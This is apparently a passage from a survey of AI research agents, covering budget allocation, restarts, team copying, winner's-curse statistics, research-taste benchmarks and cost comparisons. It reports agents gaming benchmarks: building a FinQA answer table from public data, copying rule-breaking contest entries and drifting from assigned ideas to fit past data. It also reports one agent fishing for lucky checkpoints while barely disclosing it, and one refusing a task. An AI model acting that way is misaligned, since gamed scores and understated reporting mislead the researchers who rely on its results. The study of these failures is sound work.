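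They then compared three ways of spending the same budget on 13 tasks, with scores rescaled so that 0 is the worst result on a task and 1 the best. A single long run averaged 0.47. Best-of-4, which splits the budget equally among four runs and keeps the best result, averaged 0.54. Fork-and-flush averaged 0.78. It starts four agents and lets the best one continue alone. After one-third and again after two-thirds of the budget, it makes four copies of that agent's files, gives each copy to an agent with an empty conversation history, and continues with whichever scores highest.

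Both parts of the method improved the results. On the 11 cheaper tasks, the single run averaged 0.45, clearing the conversation alone gave 0.55, branching alone gave 0.57, and the two together gave 0.71. One uninterrupted run did best on only one of the 13 tasks, a code-breaking problem.

### Starting again from the best candidate

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, went further and deleted the files as well. Using the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on four tasks, they compared a single agent, four agents working separately, and a team of four agents that could read each other's candidates and started again three times. Each arrangement had the same budget of $40 for the processor task and $20 for each of the others. At each restart, the software deleted every conversation and every candidate except the best program so far.

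| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle-drawing contest (thousands of points, higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Sliding puzzle (score, higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Code for a simulated processor (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Autoresearch (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

The figures are means of three runs. Single agents and separate agents both levelled off. In the second half of their budget, the separate agents improved by only 1.2% on the rectangle contest and 2.4% on the processor task. The team, whose agents communicated, also levelled off before each restart. Of the 36 restarts, 32 led to a new best candidate in the next round, but the gains shrank. On the rectangle contest, the three restarts added 11.2%, 4.8% and 1.7%.

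The table doesn't separate the effect of restarting from the effect of communication, because only the team restarted or communicated. A second experiment on the rectangle contest isolates restarting. Tan and colleagues took searches that had levelled off and gave each agent 30 more proposals, either in the same conversation or after a restart.

| Search that had levelled off | Continued: gain and cost | Restarted: gain and cost |
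|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% for $6.66 | 4.5% for $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% for $27.51 | 7.0% for $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% for $24.67 | 9.2% for $15.32 |

Restarting produced five to eleven times as much improvement per dollar. Part of the saving came from shorter conversations, because a model has to process the conversation so far at every turn. The team's 9.2% gain had a standard deviation of 6.9 points over three repeats, so the results don't establish that a restarted team beats restarted agents working separately.

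Tan and colleagues attribute the plateaus to how agents behave as their history grows. On the rectangle contest, agents began by changing around 100 lines of code at a time. The single agent was changing only a few lines by the time it had spent $4. Before the team of agents first restarted, its typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30, and its reasoning per proposal fell from about 28,000 tokens to 7,000.

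On the processor task, single agents often stopped trying. Of 763 turns, 532 produced no new candidate, and those turns took 66% of the money spent on the model. In all but one of those turns, the agent read at most one file, changed nothing and said it had reached a plateau. One agent wrote at 1,710 cycles that it had "reached the practical limit of this machine configuration". It later got down to 1,644 cycles, and the team with restarts reached 1,077.

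Small edits don't prove that an agent is stuck, because they can be sensible when a program is nearly as good as it can get. The second experiment makes this explanation less likely, because both groups of agents started from the same best program. Over the next ten proposals, the restarted agents typically changed 40 lines at a time, while those that continued changed six. But a restart removes both the conversation and the old candidates, so the experiment can't show which of them held the agents back.

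Larger changes often need more than one attempt before they improve the result. After a restart on the processor task, when the team's best was 1,201 cycles, one agent tried a new way of reading data. Its first version took 1,409 cycles and its second only matched the old record. The agent then used a technique from a teammate's code and reached 1,136 cycles.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Ning and colleagues, whose agents did much worse without a record of past trials. Those agents began every session with an empty conversation and read only a short summary of recent results and failures. Agents may do best with a brief record of what others have tried and without the long discussion that produced it. Neither experiment tested that combination against the alternatives.

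### Teams, copying and the loss of variety

Communication between agents can raise the quality of each attempt, but it also makes the attempts more alike. Wang and colleagues measured both effects by dividing 100 agents into teams in different ways. Members of each team could post and read notes on a shared forum.

Averaged over the 12 tasks, the best of ten teams of ten scored 27% higher than the best of 100 separate agents. On the network-classification task, for example, a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best-of-K formula gives an expected best of 92.1 for ten teams. The expected best of 100 single agents is 81.7, because their low average outweighs the benefit of more attempts.

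One team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, by 8% to 30%. It also scored lower than a team of 64 on each task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to copying. In one of the smaller teams, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team, but it can lead a large one to settle on a single approach. The evidence on large teams is limited, because each team size had only one to five runs and the forum's index didn't list every post for teams of 64 or more.

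Longer sessions helped even less. On the network-classification task, doubling an agent's time from six to 12 hours raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for six hours used the same total agent time and scored 5.4 points higher than one.

*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) reports that better methods of choosing among candidate solutions made results more consistent but did less to raise the best scores, possibly because the agents' solutions were too similar.

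Adding agents can keep improving the result even in very large groups when a job divides into many parts. *Agensh* (2026) describes agents that had six hours to recreate pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. One agent's version passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents' version passed 50.9% and 1,024 agents' version passed 55.1%. Each doubling added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 after that. Different agents can work on different file formats at the same time, but it is much harder to divide the work when the goal is a single better idea.

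### Short tasks and open-ended research

All of these tasks have a fixed goal and a program that scores every attempt, so researchers can measure the returns to extra trials precisely. Much research has neither a fixed goal nor a scoring program. Wang and colleagues note that without a reliable scorer, picking the best team's result would itself become a problem.

Measuring returns against a fixed goal may also understate the long-run returns in a whole field. A percentile rank cannot exceed 100, and a piece of code needs some minimum number of cycles. But scientists who exhaust one question can move to another or build on a discovery, as the NanoChat agents did when they used faster code to do more training.

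The slow growth of best-of-K likewise depends on assuming a normal distribution, which makes extreme results very rare. If the value of research ideas has a heavy tail, so that a few are worth far more than the rest, the value of the best one grows much faster with the number of attempts. For example, if the chance that an idea's value exceeds x is proportional to 1/x², the best of 100 times as many ideas is about ten times as valuable. Tasks that measure percentage gains on an existing recipe can't show whether the value of research ideas has such a tail.

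Kaggle results may also overstate how inventive the agents are. Many winning Kaggle solutions are public, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that a longer search could give a model more chances to recall one. When they ran AIRA2 on 20 tasks drawn from recent machine-learning research, it beat the best published result on 11. An audit found that only six of those 11 results were free of problems such as training on test data, and the six relied on familiar techniques such as averaging several models. The agents that Ning and colleagues studied also combined and repaired known techniques, and none proposed anything as original as the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

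OpenAI's agents used a much larger search to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the group that found the proof ran about ten thousand agents at once. People chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and passed ideas from one group to another. OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how much the number of agents contributed.

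## False discoveries when many results are compared

A search keeps the candidate with the highest score, and a high score can come from luck as well as from quality. The more candidates a pipeline compares, the more luck inflates the top score, so part of the improvement it reports is not real.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose the candidates' true quality is normally distributed with variance s², and each measured score equals the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance e². The measured scores then have variance s² + e².

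1. The best of K measured scores lies √(s² + e²) × a(K) above the mean on average, where a(K) is the expected best of K standard normal draws (2.51 for 100 draws).
2. A score that lies d above the mean owes part of d to quality and part to luck, in proportion to their variances. The expected true advantage is therefore d × s² / (s² + e²).
3. Step 2 holds for every candidate, including the winner, so the real share of the winner's apparent gain is s² / (s² + e²).

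The illusory share of the apparent gain does not depend on the number of trials. If the two variances are equal, half the apparent gain is illusory after either ten trials or 10,000. The illusory amount still grows with more trials. When s and e both equal 1, the best of ten candidates appears to gain 2.18 but really gains 1.09, while the best of 10,000 appears to gain 5.44 but really gains 2.72.

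Extra trials still help when results are noisy, but each one helps less. If the noise has the same variance as the candidates' true quality, the best-scoring candidate from 100 noisy trials is about as good as the best from 16 exact trials.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested this kind of statistical model on small language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the language model sees four of its mistakes and writes four new versions of its instructions. The loop keeps the best version if it beats the current one on a fixed set of test questions. The researchers also scored every version on 600 questions not used in the loop. With 16 test questions, the winner's real advantage over the other versions was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. The normal-distribution model predicted this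 share with an average error of about six percentage points, but was too optimistic where a few rewrites had extreme effects.

A rule that keeps every apparent improvement works especially badly when most changes are harmful. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements. Suppose a change truly lowers the score by e, one standard deviation of the measurement error. It will still appear to beat the current version about 16% of the time, and in those cases the logged gain will average about half of e.

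### Chance, overfitting, bugs and gaming

The formula covers only random error. Scores can also be misleading when a search has adapted to its test set, the scoring code is wrong, or an agent has found a way to score well without solving the task.

The first changes that Hu and Tang's loops accepted illustrate random error well, because no earlier decision had used the test questions. The measured gains from those changes were too high by an average of 9.1 percentage points with 16 test questions, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. The gap was larger at the end of a run, after 20 rounds with the same questions, when the final score exceeded accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. In classifying bank customers' queries, the 16-question score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on unseen questions did not improve.

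Overfitting to a reused test set begins when earlier results shape later candidates, because the search then favours changes that suit the set's particular examples. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a language model improve a program that predicts forest types from map data. Over 200 rounds, the model proposed up to eight changes at a time, and the same 2,000 examples were used to decide which to keep. Across 30 runs, the search accepted about 390 changes, 75 of which brought no improvement on 50,000 unseen examples.

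Many of those 75 errors were probably due to chance rather than overfitting, since a conventional significance test on each candidate cut them to four. Sun and colleagues then used a much stricter test and told the model only whether each change had been accepted, not its score. This version accepted no false improvements and ended with the same real gain as the original search, about seven percentage points. The false improvements had therefore done little harm to the final program, but a reader who treated every accepted change as a finding would have been wrong in a fifth of cases.

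A bug can produce a far larger error than either chance or overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an agent in a Kaggle competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The agent's code stored the correct outcomes as text but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The mismatch raised no error, and the function returned a loss of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. A search that selects programs by this score will keep the faulty one as its best candidate, because no other program can score higher.

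An agent can game a benchmark even when the scoring code has no errors. One of the tasks on which AIRA2 beat the best published result was FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The agent downloaded the original dataset from a public website, extracted the answers and built a table that matched each test question to its answer. It scored 1.0, compared with a published record of 0.78. It also trained a model, but used it only for questions missing from the table.

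Agents that learn from each other can spread an invalid method. *What Parameter Golf taught us*, OpenAI's retrospective on the contest, reports that some entries that broke the rules scored unusually well. Other contestants' agents sometimes copied those entries and built on the same invalid method.

### How AIRA2 hides its evaluation

In AIRA2, agents do not score their own candidates. The system's designers split the labelled data at random before a search begins, and every candidate in every run uses the same split.

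| Data | Share of labelled data | What the agents see | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 80% | Examples and correct answers | Training models |
| Search set | 10% | One score per candidate | Ranking candidates during the search |
| Validation set | 10% | Nothing | Choosing the final submission |
| Test set | Separate | Nothing | Measuring the final result |

The orchestrator receives scores on the search set during the search. It doesn't use the validation scores until the search has ended, and it never receives the test scores.

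Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured the benefit of hidden evaluation by running a version in which agents divided the data themselves and reported their own scores, as in earlier systems. They reported that this version scored 13.0 percentile points lower after 24 hours and 18.4 lower after 72 hours, though their table of average results gives slightly larger losses of 15.0 and 19.7 points. It stood at the 57th percentile after 24 hours and the 56th after 72, so two more days on eight GPUs brought no improvement.

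Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute such plateaus mostly to noise, meaning lucky data splits and false successes, whereas earlier work attributed them to overfitting. Their evidence is a comparison between two ways of choosing the final submission. When they chose the candidate with the best search score, test results kept improving as the search went on. Those results should have worsened if the agents had in effect memorised the search set. Choosing by the untouched validation set gave almost the same results, which would be unlikely if the search scores had become badly inflated.

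The comparison is good evidence against memorisation in AIRA2. It is weaker evidence about what went wrong in the version without hidden evaluation, because that version changed the data splits, the scoring code and the agents' access to answers together. Bugs like the perfect loss could have caused part of the damage. The designers also expect that true overfitting may become a problem when agents have more compute. A private split could not have protected FinQA, because its answers were on a public website.

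### Trading signals chosen on past data

Financial research is particularly exposed to false discoveries because prices are noisy and researchers can't collect more past prices. In *From Search to Research*, Deng, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that design trading signals, which are formulas that rank stocks by expected performance. In each of 50 tasks, the agent received an economic idea from a broker's report on the Chinese stock market. It wrote a formula, tested it on data from January 2013 to June 2024, and revised it over ten rounds. A separate program scored the formula on data from July 2024 to July 2026, and the agents never saw those scores.

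The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, a signal's average return divided by the variability of its returns, expressed per year. By a rough calculation, the Sharpe ratio of a worthless signal, measured over 11.5 years, varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The best of 1,000 unrelated, worthless signals would therefore have a ratio of almost 1 on past data, so a search could easily select it even though its ratio would average zero afterwards.

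Most of the gains in the study held up on the later data. All nine models had a higher average Sharpe ratio after ten rounds than after three, and Claude Opus 5 rose from 2.01 to 2.66. One model, DeepSeek-V3.1, fell from 1.17 after six rounds to 1.05 after ten. With three of the models, the researchers also ran five separate two-round searches and picked the signal that performed best on past data. These picks did better on the later data than the result of a single ten-round search, so past performance was useful for choosing signals.

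Deng and colleagues report only the later scores, not the scores on past data, so we can't tell how much of the apparent gain disappeared. The test is also short. Over two years, chance can shift a single signal's Sharpe ratio by about 0.7. The newest models' training data may cover part of the test period, in which case the test data was not fully unseen. Even a real signal can stop working once enough traders use it.

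The agents also drifted from the ideas they were supposed to test. A separate AI model rated how faithfully each formula followed its assigned idea, and the average rating fell between rounds six and ten for seven of the nine models. Some agents added an unrelated signal or dropped a term that defined the idea, because the change improved results on past data. After such a change, a higher score is weak evidence that the original idea was right.

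*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) describes a similar danger in biology and medicine. An agent with a fixed dataset can quickly try many data-cleaning methods, models and statistical tests, but it cannot run a new experiment. Its extra trials mainly produce more hypotheses that the same data seem to support.

### What checking costs in trials

Repeat runs reduce random error, but each one uses compute that could have tested another idea. Suppose a team can afford 100 runs, and true quality and measurement error both have a standard deviation of 1. Running each idea r times and averaging the scores cuts the error variance to 1/r, but leaves only 100/r ideas. The formula for the winner's gain then gives these results:

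| Use of 100 runs | Apparent gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ideas, one run each | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 50 ideas, two runs each | 2.75 | 1.84 |
| 25 ideas, four runs each | 2.20 | 1.76 |
| 10 ideas, ten runs each | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| 80 ideas once, then four more runs for each of the best five | about 2.5 | about 2.1 |

Testing 50 ideas twice finds a slightly better winner than testing 100 ideas once. Its apparent gain is more than a fifth smaller, though, so it looks worse to anyone who reads only the scores. The last plan does best because it still tests 80 ideas and repeats tests only for candidates that might win.

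The best way to divide tests between new ideas and repeats depends on the noise. If the error variance were four times the variance in quality, testing 25 ideas four times each would yield a real gain of 1.39, compared with 1.12 for testing 100 ideas once each. If the error were negligible, it would be better to test each idea only once.

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent for spacecraft control problems that uses repeats selectively. The agent first measures how much the score varies between runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets a run's random choices. It then tests its best result on a new seed and tries more seeds only if the first test is inconclusive.

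Testing on fresh data can correct a reported gain with few extra evaluations. In Hu and Tang's study, a typical loop with 16 questions used 1,280 evaluations. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions took another 128. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains, and resolving differences of a few points would take several hundred questions.

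Using 256 test questions instead of 16 throughout the search made each comparison take 16 times as much compute, and the benefit varied. On a task of classifying questions by type, it raised the smallest model's real gain from 13.7 points to 24.2. On school mathematics problems, it made no clear difference. The researchers also tested GEPA, an established program for improving instructions, with a fixed budget. It found equally good instructions with either number of questions, because the smaller set left room for about ten times as much search.

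Stricter rules for accepting a change did not improve whole runs either. Under one rule, the loop picked the version that scored best on half the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Loops with this rule ended 1.6 points below loops that accepted any apparent gain, a difference that could be due to chance. A pipeline may therefore work well when it searches with noisy scores that take little compute, as long as someone measures the final result on data the search did not use.

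The faulty loss function returns a perfect score every time, so neither repeats nor fresh data would have exposed it. Independent replication can catch such a bug because someone else writes the code again and runs it, ideally on new data. The team of specialist agents found 16 improvements in 200 trials. If replicating one result takes as much compute as ten ordinary trials, replicating all 16 would take as much as 160 trials. Replicating only the final recipe would take as much as ten trials, or 5% of the original search.

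Reanalysing old measurements takes less work than replication but catches fewer errors. AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation*, a guide to the field, gives the example of A-Lab, an automated laboratory that makes new materials. A manual reanalysis of its X-ray data supported 36 of the 40 successes the lab first reported and was inconclusive for the other four. The reanalysis didn't require making the materials again, but it could have missed a fault in how the lab made them.

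### Whether validation is becoming the bottleneck

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that testing will increasingly limit science, because AI agents can easily produce many hypotheses and candidate solutions while most tests remain slow and expensive. If laboratories can run only a fixed number of tests, more hypotheses mean a longer queue. The essay concludes that the gap between proposing and validating ideas is widening in most disciplines, and it calls for more public spending on experimental facilities and automated laboratories.

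The microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads antibiotic resistance. Their result was still unpublished when Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's system for generating hypotheses. Within two days the system returned five explanations and ranked the team's own first. Only the team's laboratory work showed that this explanation, rather than one of the other four, was right.

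Ranking candidates better can partly reduce this problem, because a laboratory then needs fewer tests for each success. In a search for drugs against liver scarring, a Stanford researcher chose two candidates and Co-Scientist chose three. Neither of the researcher's choices worked in human liver cells, while two of the system's did. Five drugs are too few to establish a success rate, and all five still needed the same laboratory test.

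The essay draws on interviews with ten Google DeepMind researchers and engineers, and it does not measure the backlog in any field. The company also has a stake, since it builds the agents and is investing in automated laboratories. The essay's argument is still plausible for any field in which testing an idea takes much longer than coming up with one. Automated laboratories will help only some of these fields, because more robots do not make cells grow faster.

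Mathematics is the main exception. An agent can write a proof in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. The measurement error e² in the formula is then zero, so all of the winner's gain is real. Even a thousand failed attempts don't weaken a proof that passes. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask.

When computers check proofs, human understanding becomes the bottleneck. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on the proof-writing agent Aletheia, warns in the essay of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Much of mathematics also hasn't been translated into formal languages. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language and uses a second AI component to look for flaws. It solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a week, but this kind of checker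 can make mistakes, which a Lean proof largely rules out.

Machine learning results are easier to check than those in biology but harder than those in mathematics, because a computer can rerun an experiment but cannot always determine whether it followed the rules. According to AI Engineer, the organisers of Parameter Golf independently reproduced every record on the main leaderboard. They received too many submissions to inspect by hand, so they used automated screening to decide which ones needed human review.

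## Choosing better experiments, and the cost of agents compared with people

A pipeline can also get more from its compute by running better experiments. *Research taste* is skill at choosing experiments that will be informative or successful. People have so far supplied most of it, so the returns to extra compute depend partly on whether agents can choose experiments as well as people do, and on how much the agents cost.

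### Taste as a multiplier on compute

Progress is roughly the number of trials times their average value. If 2% of trials bring an improvement, 100 trials yield two improvements. A researcher with a 4% hit rate gets four from the same 100 trials, as many as 200 trials would yield at 2%. Doubling the hit rate therefore raises output as much as doubling experiment compute. For this reason, *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste in language models, treats taste as a compute multiplier.

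The rule is only approximate, because better taste can also improve the ideas. Suppose the value of ideas follows a normal distribution and better taste raises the average by half a standard deviation. The best of ten such ideas is then about as good as the best of 30 ordinary ones, and the best of 100 is about as good as the best of 450. The same gain in taste is therefore equivalent to having about three times the compute in the small search and 4.5 times in the large one, because each extra trial adds less as the search grows, while the shift in the average stays the same.

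Hit rates can also be misleading. An agent that proposes only small, safe adjustments may succeed often but gain little, and a failed trial can be valuable if it rules out a whole approach. *You can't skip exploration* divides research output into throughput, the quality of the choice of experiments, and modelling efficiency, which is how much general insight a researcher draws from each result. The "value of the average trial" combines the last two.

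Taste also depends on the number of trials. *Research is exploration* describes taste as a stock that researchers build up by observing experiments, either directly or through textbooks and conversations with experts. The stock becomes less useful as a field moves into areas where old lessons no longer hold. If this is right, extra compute helps first by allowing more trials and later by improving the choice of experiments. But lessons from small experiments may not hold in larger ones. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, for example, found that mixup hurt a small image network and helped a larger one.

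An agent could learn research taste by predicting the results of past experiments, since a researcher who can foresee a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn's *TasteVal* tested this skill on 1,173 experiments. Each model read the description of an experiment and the scores of earlier ones in the same run, then predicted the new score. Always repeating the previous score gives an error of 0.61, and random variation makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed roughly half of the gap between these errors.

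Human opinion is less reliable to learn from. Anthropic asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, and their initial preferences matched each other's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion and filtering, Anthropic kept 92 pairs of proposals and estimates that a human researcher would agree with the preferred choice in 77% of them. Claude Fable 5 agreed in 60%, the highest rate of the models Anthropic tested.

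### How TasteVal measured efficiency

TasteVal separates choosing experiments from coding them. The model or person under test describes each experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, implements it and reports the results. The coding agent isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model. Each run allows 40 hours of compute on one H100 GPU, one experiment at a time, and lasts at most 120 hours in total.

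Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published one unused task as an example. In it, the researcher selects 500 million tokens of training text from a pool ten times as large, covering nine languages. The pool has about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, and every language counts equally in the score. The researcher has to decide which pages to discard and how often to repeat the scarce languages.

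The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

To compare two runs, Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of the weaker one and ask how much compute each run needed to reach it:

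1. The weaker run counts as having used its whole budget of 40 GPU-hours.
2. The stronger run counts only the GPU-hours it had used when it first reached that score.
3. The *compute multiplier* is the expert's compute divided by the model's.

If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the expert passes the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. This method can't measure how far a model exceeds the expert's best score, so the researchers compared the newest models with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and converted the result into expert units.

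Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and the multipliers often differ enormously between them. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but leaving it out for everyone barely changed the result. An average run cost $282, including GPU time, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The final scores were much closer. Opus 5.5's gain over a weak starting solution was only 1.14 times the best expert's. Late in a run, scores rise so slowly that a small lead can represent many hours of compute. This may help explain why the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months.

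The baseline was demanding because it compared a model's average run with the best of several human attempts. But the tasks suited the models in other ways, since each had a clear score with little noise that usually took less than ten minutes to compute. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data, so the model had to build its own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier on these tasks fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance because there were so few tasks, and the experts never attempted the harder version.

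The experts also handled noise better. The strongest first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

None of the 540 final submissions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined published techniques. The experts didn't invent anything either, so success on these tasks seems to depend more on combining known techniques well than on inventing new ones. In Prime Intellect's own tests on model training, models differed in which experiments they chose, but again no run produced a fundamentally new method.

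### Inventing a method and answering an open question

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, directly tested whether agents could invent a new way of post-training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their work with a method that people had recently published in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning on code or mathematics, a model learns from a single number per attempt, such as a pass-or-fail score. The human method also uses written feedback, such as an error message, to help the model work out which parts of its attempt went wrong.

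GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains from outside the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

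Both agents inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the ones that scored well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. A person would have to check every result from such an agent, so the agent would save less labour.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, while Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several negative results. Neither matched the original result, so they also had difficulty carrying out a known idea.

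The test is limited because it compares agents with one human method that succeeded well enough to publish, and many human projects fail. Owen and Bye also don't report what a human team would have achieved with the same 3,000 GPU-hours.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) also removed the fixed score. The study gave agents running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one question per agent. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data in a table differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, plus GPU credits, to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

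They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken GPU machines, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but their judgement failed later. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, mostly on artificial data, and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then spent the remaining days arguing that no such detector could work.

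The agents could consult an AI reviewer, which never recommended accepting a draft. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent all the money in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and made many of the same mistakes.

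| Test | Fixed in advance | Left to the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal* | Problem, data and score | Choosing and interpreting experiments | Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt |
| Owen and Bye | Goal, baseline and score | Inventing a method, coding it and testing it | GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human gain, and Fable 5 made no improvement |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Research question | Hypotheses, data, measures and argument | Original authors rejected both papers |

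Differences between models don't fully explain these results. Opus 4.8, which failed both open-ended projects, had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the best experts. It apparently chose experiments well when it had a score to measure its progress, but badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer.

But the evidence on open-ended tasks comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Neither group tested Opus 5.5.

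### The expenditure horizon

Experts on TasteVal cost about 30 times as much as the best agent, so comparing them at equal GPU time is a poor guide to which is better value. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that counts all costs in dollars. It uses two curves of improvement against spending on a given problem, one for people and one for an agent. The agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which the curves cross. Below that budget, the agent achieves more than people would for the same money, while above it people achieve more.

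METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun. To estimate the human curve, it interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. The six records took about 142 hours of work and shortened training by 9.8% in total, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, and raised the estimates because they were lower than the hours the contributors reported. This gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% reduction in training time costs roughly $2,500 in human labour.

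That figure leaves out GPU costs, which were only about $3,000 to $4,000 per contributor across all their records. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The figure also leaves out research by other people whose papers inspired some of the records.

Six models then worked on the recipe from March 2026, which trained in about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, and usually spent 70–90% of it on experiments. METR did at least 40 reruns of every solution that an agent had logged as progress. In these reruns, the gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were zero. The other four models' gains shrank but did not disappear, and their horizons were between $600 and $3,300.

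Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon. With $3,300, people would have gained about 1.3% at METR's estimated rate, the same as Opus 4.8. With $10,000, they would have gained about 4%, while Opus 4.8 ended at roughly 1.5%.

These horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Horizon of Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
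| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. The $14,400 figure is also extrapolated from the curve, since no run spent that much. The small size of the agents' gains is more certain than the exact budget at which people overtake them.

The horizons might also overstate the agents' value, because METR calculated them before asking which changes the contest's maintainer would accept. For example, Opus 4.8 gained about 0.55% by letting training run past its planned end until the loss reached the target. The maintainer rejected this change as too closely fitted to one contest.

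### Low apples and high apples

In March 2026, Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR proposed the apple-picking model to explain the crossing curves. The model treats possible improvements as apples on a tree. Agents pick the low ones quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones. People pick more slowly but can reach higher.

Suppose an agent can find only four improvements, each worth 1% and costing $500. People can find improvements of any kind, also worth 1% each, for $2,500. With $2,000, the agent gains 4% and people gain less than 1%. With $10,000, people also gain 4%, and with more money they overtake the agent. The best plan for a budget of $12,000 is to spend $2,000 on the agent and the rest on people, which gains 8%, compared with 4.8% for people alone and 4% for the agent alone.

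In this example, a second agent of the same kind adds nothing, because the first has already picked every apple within reach. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post that quotes the model's main claims, says more generally that two agents are not as good as two humans, even though one agent may be as good as one human. Each new generation of models should therefore bring a jump in progress followed by a plateau. Frequent releases and new human discoveries can make the overall trend look smooth.

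The model also predicts shorter horizons on problems where agents have already worked. This may partly explain the low figures for NanoGPT, since the starting recipe already included at least one AI-generated improvement. A horizon of $3,300 equals only about 22 hours of human labour at METR's wage, whereas Cunningham loosely estimated in March that agents could advance an optimisation problem by about a month of professional work.

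In earlier tests, people also overtook agents when given more time. *RE-Bench* compared agents with 61 human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but METR notes that people did better than agents when both had longer.

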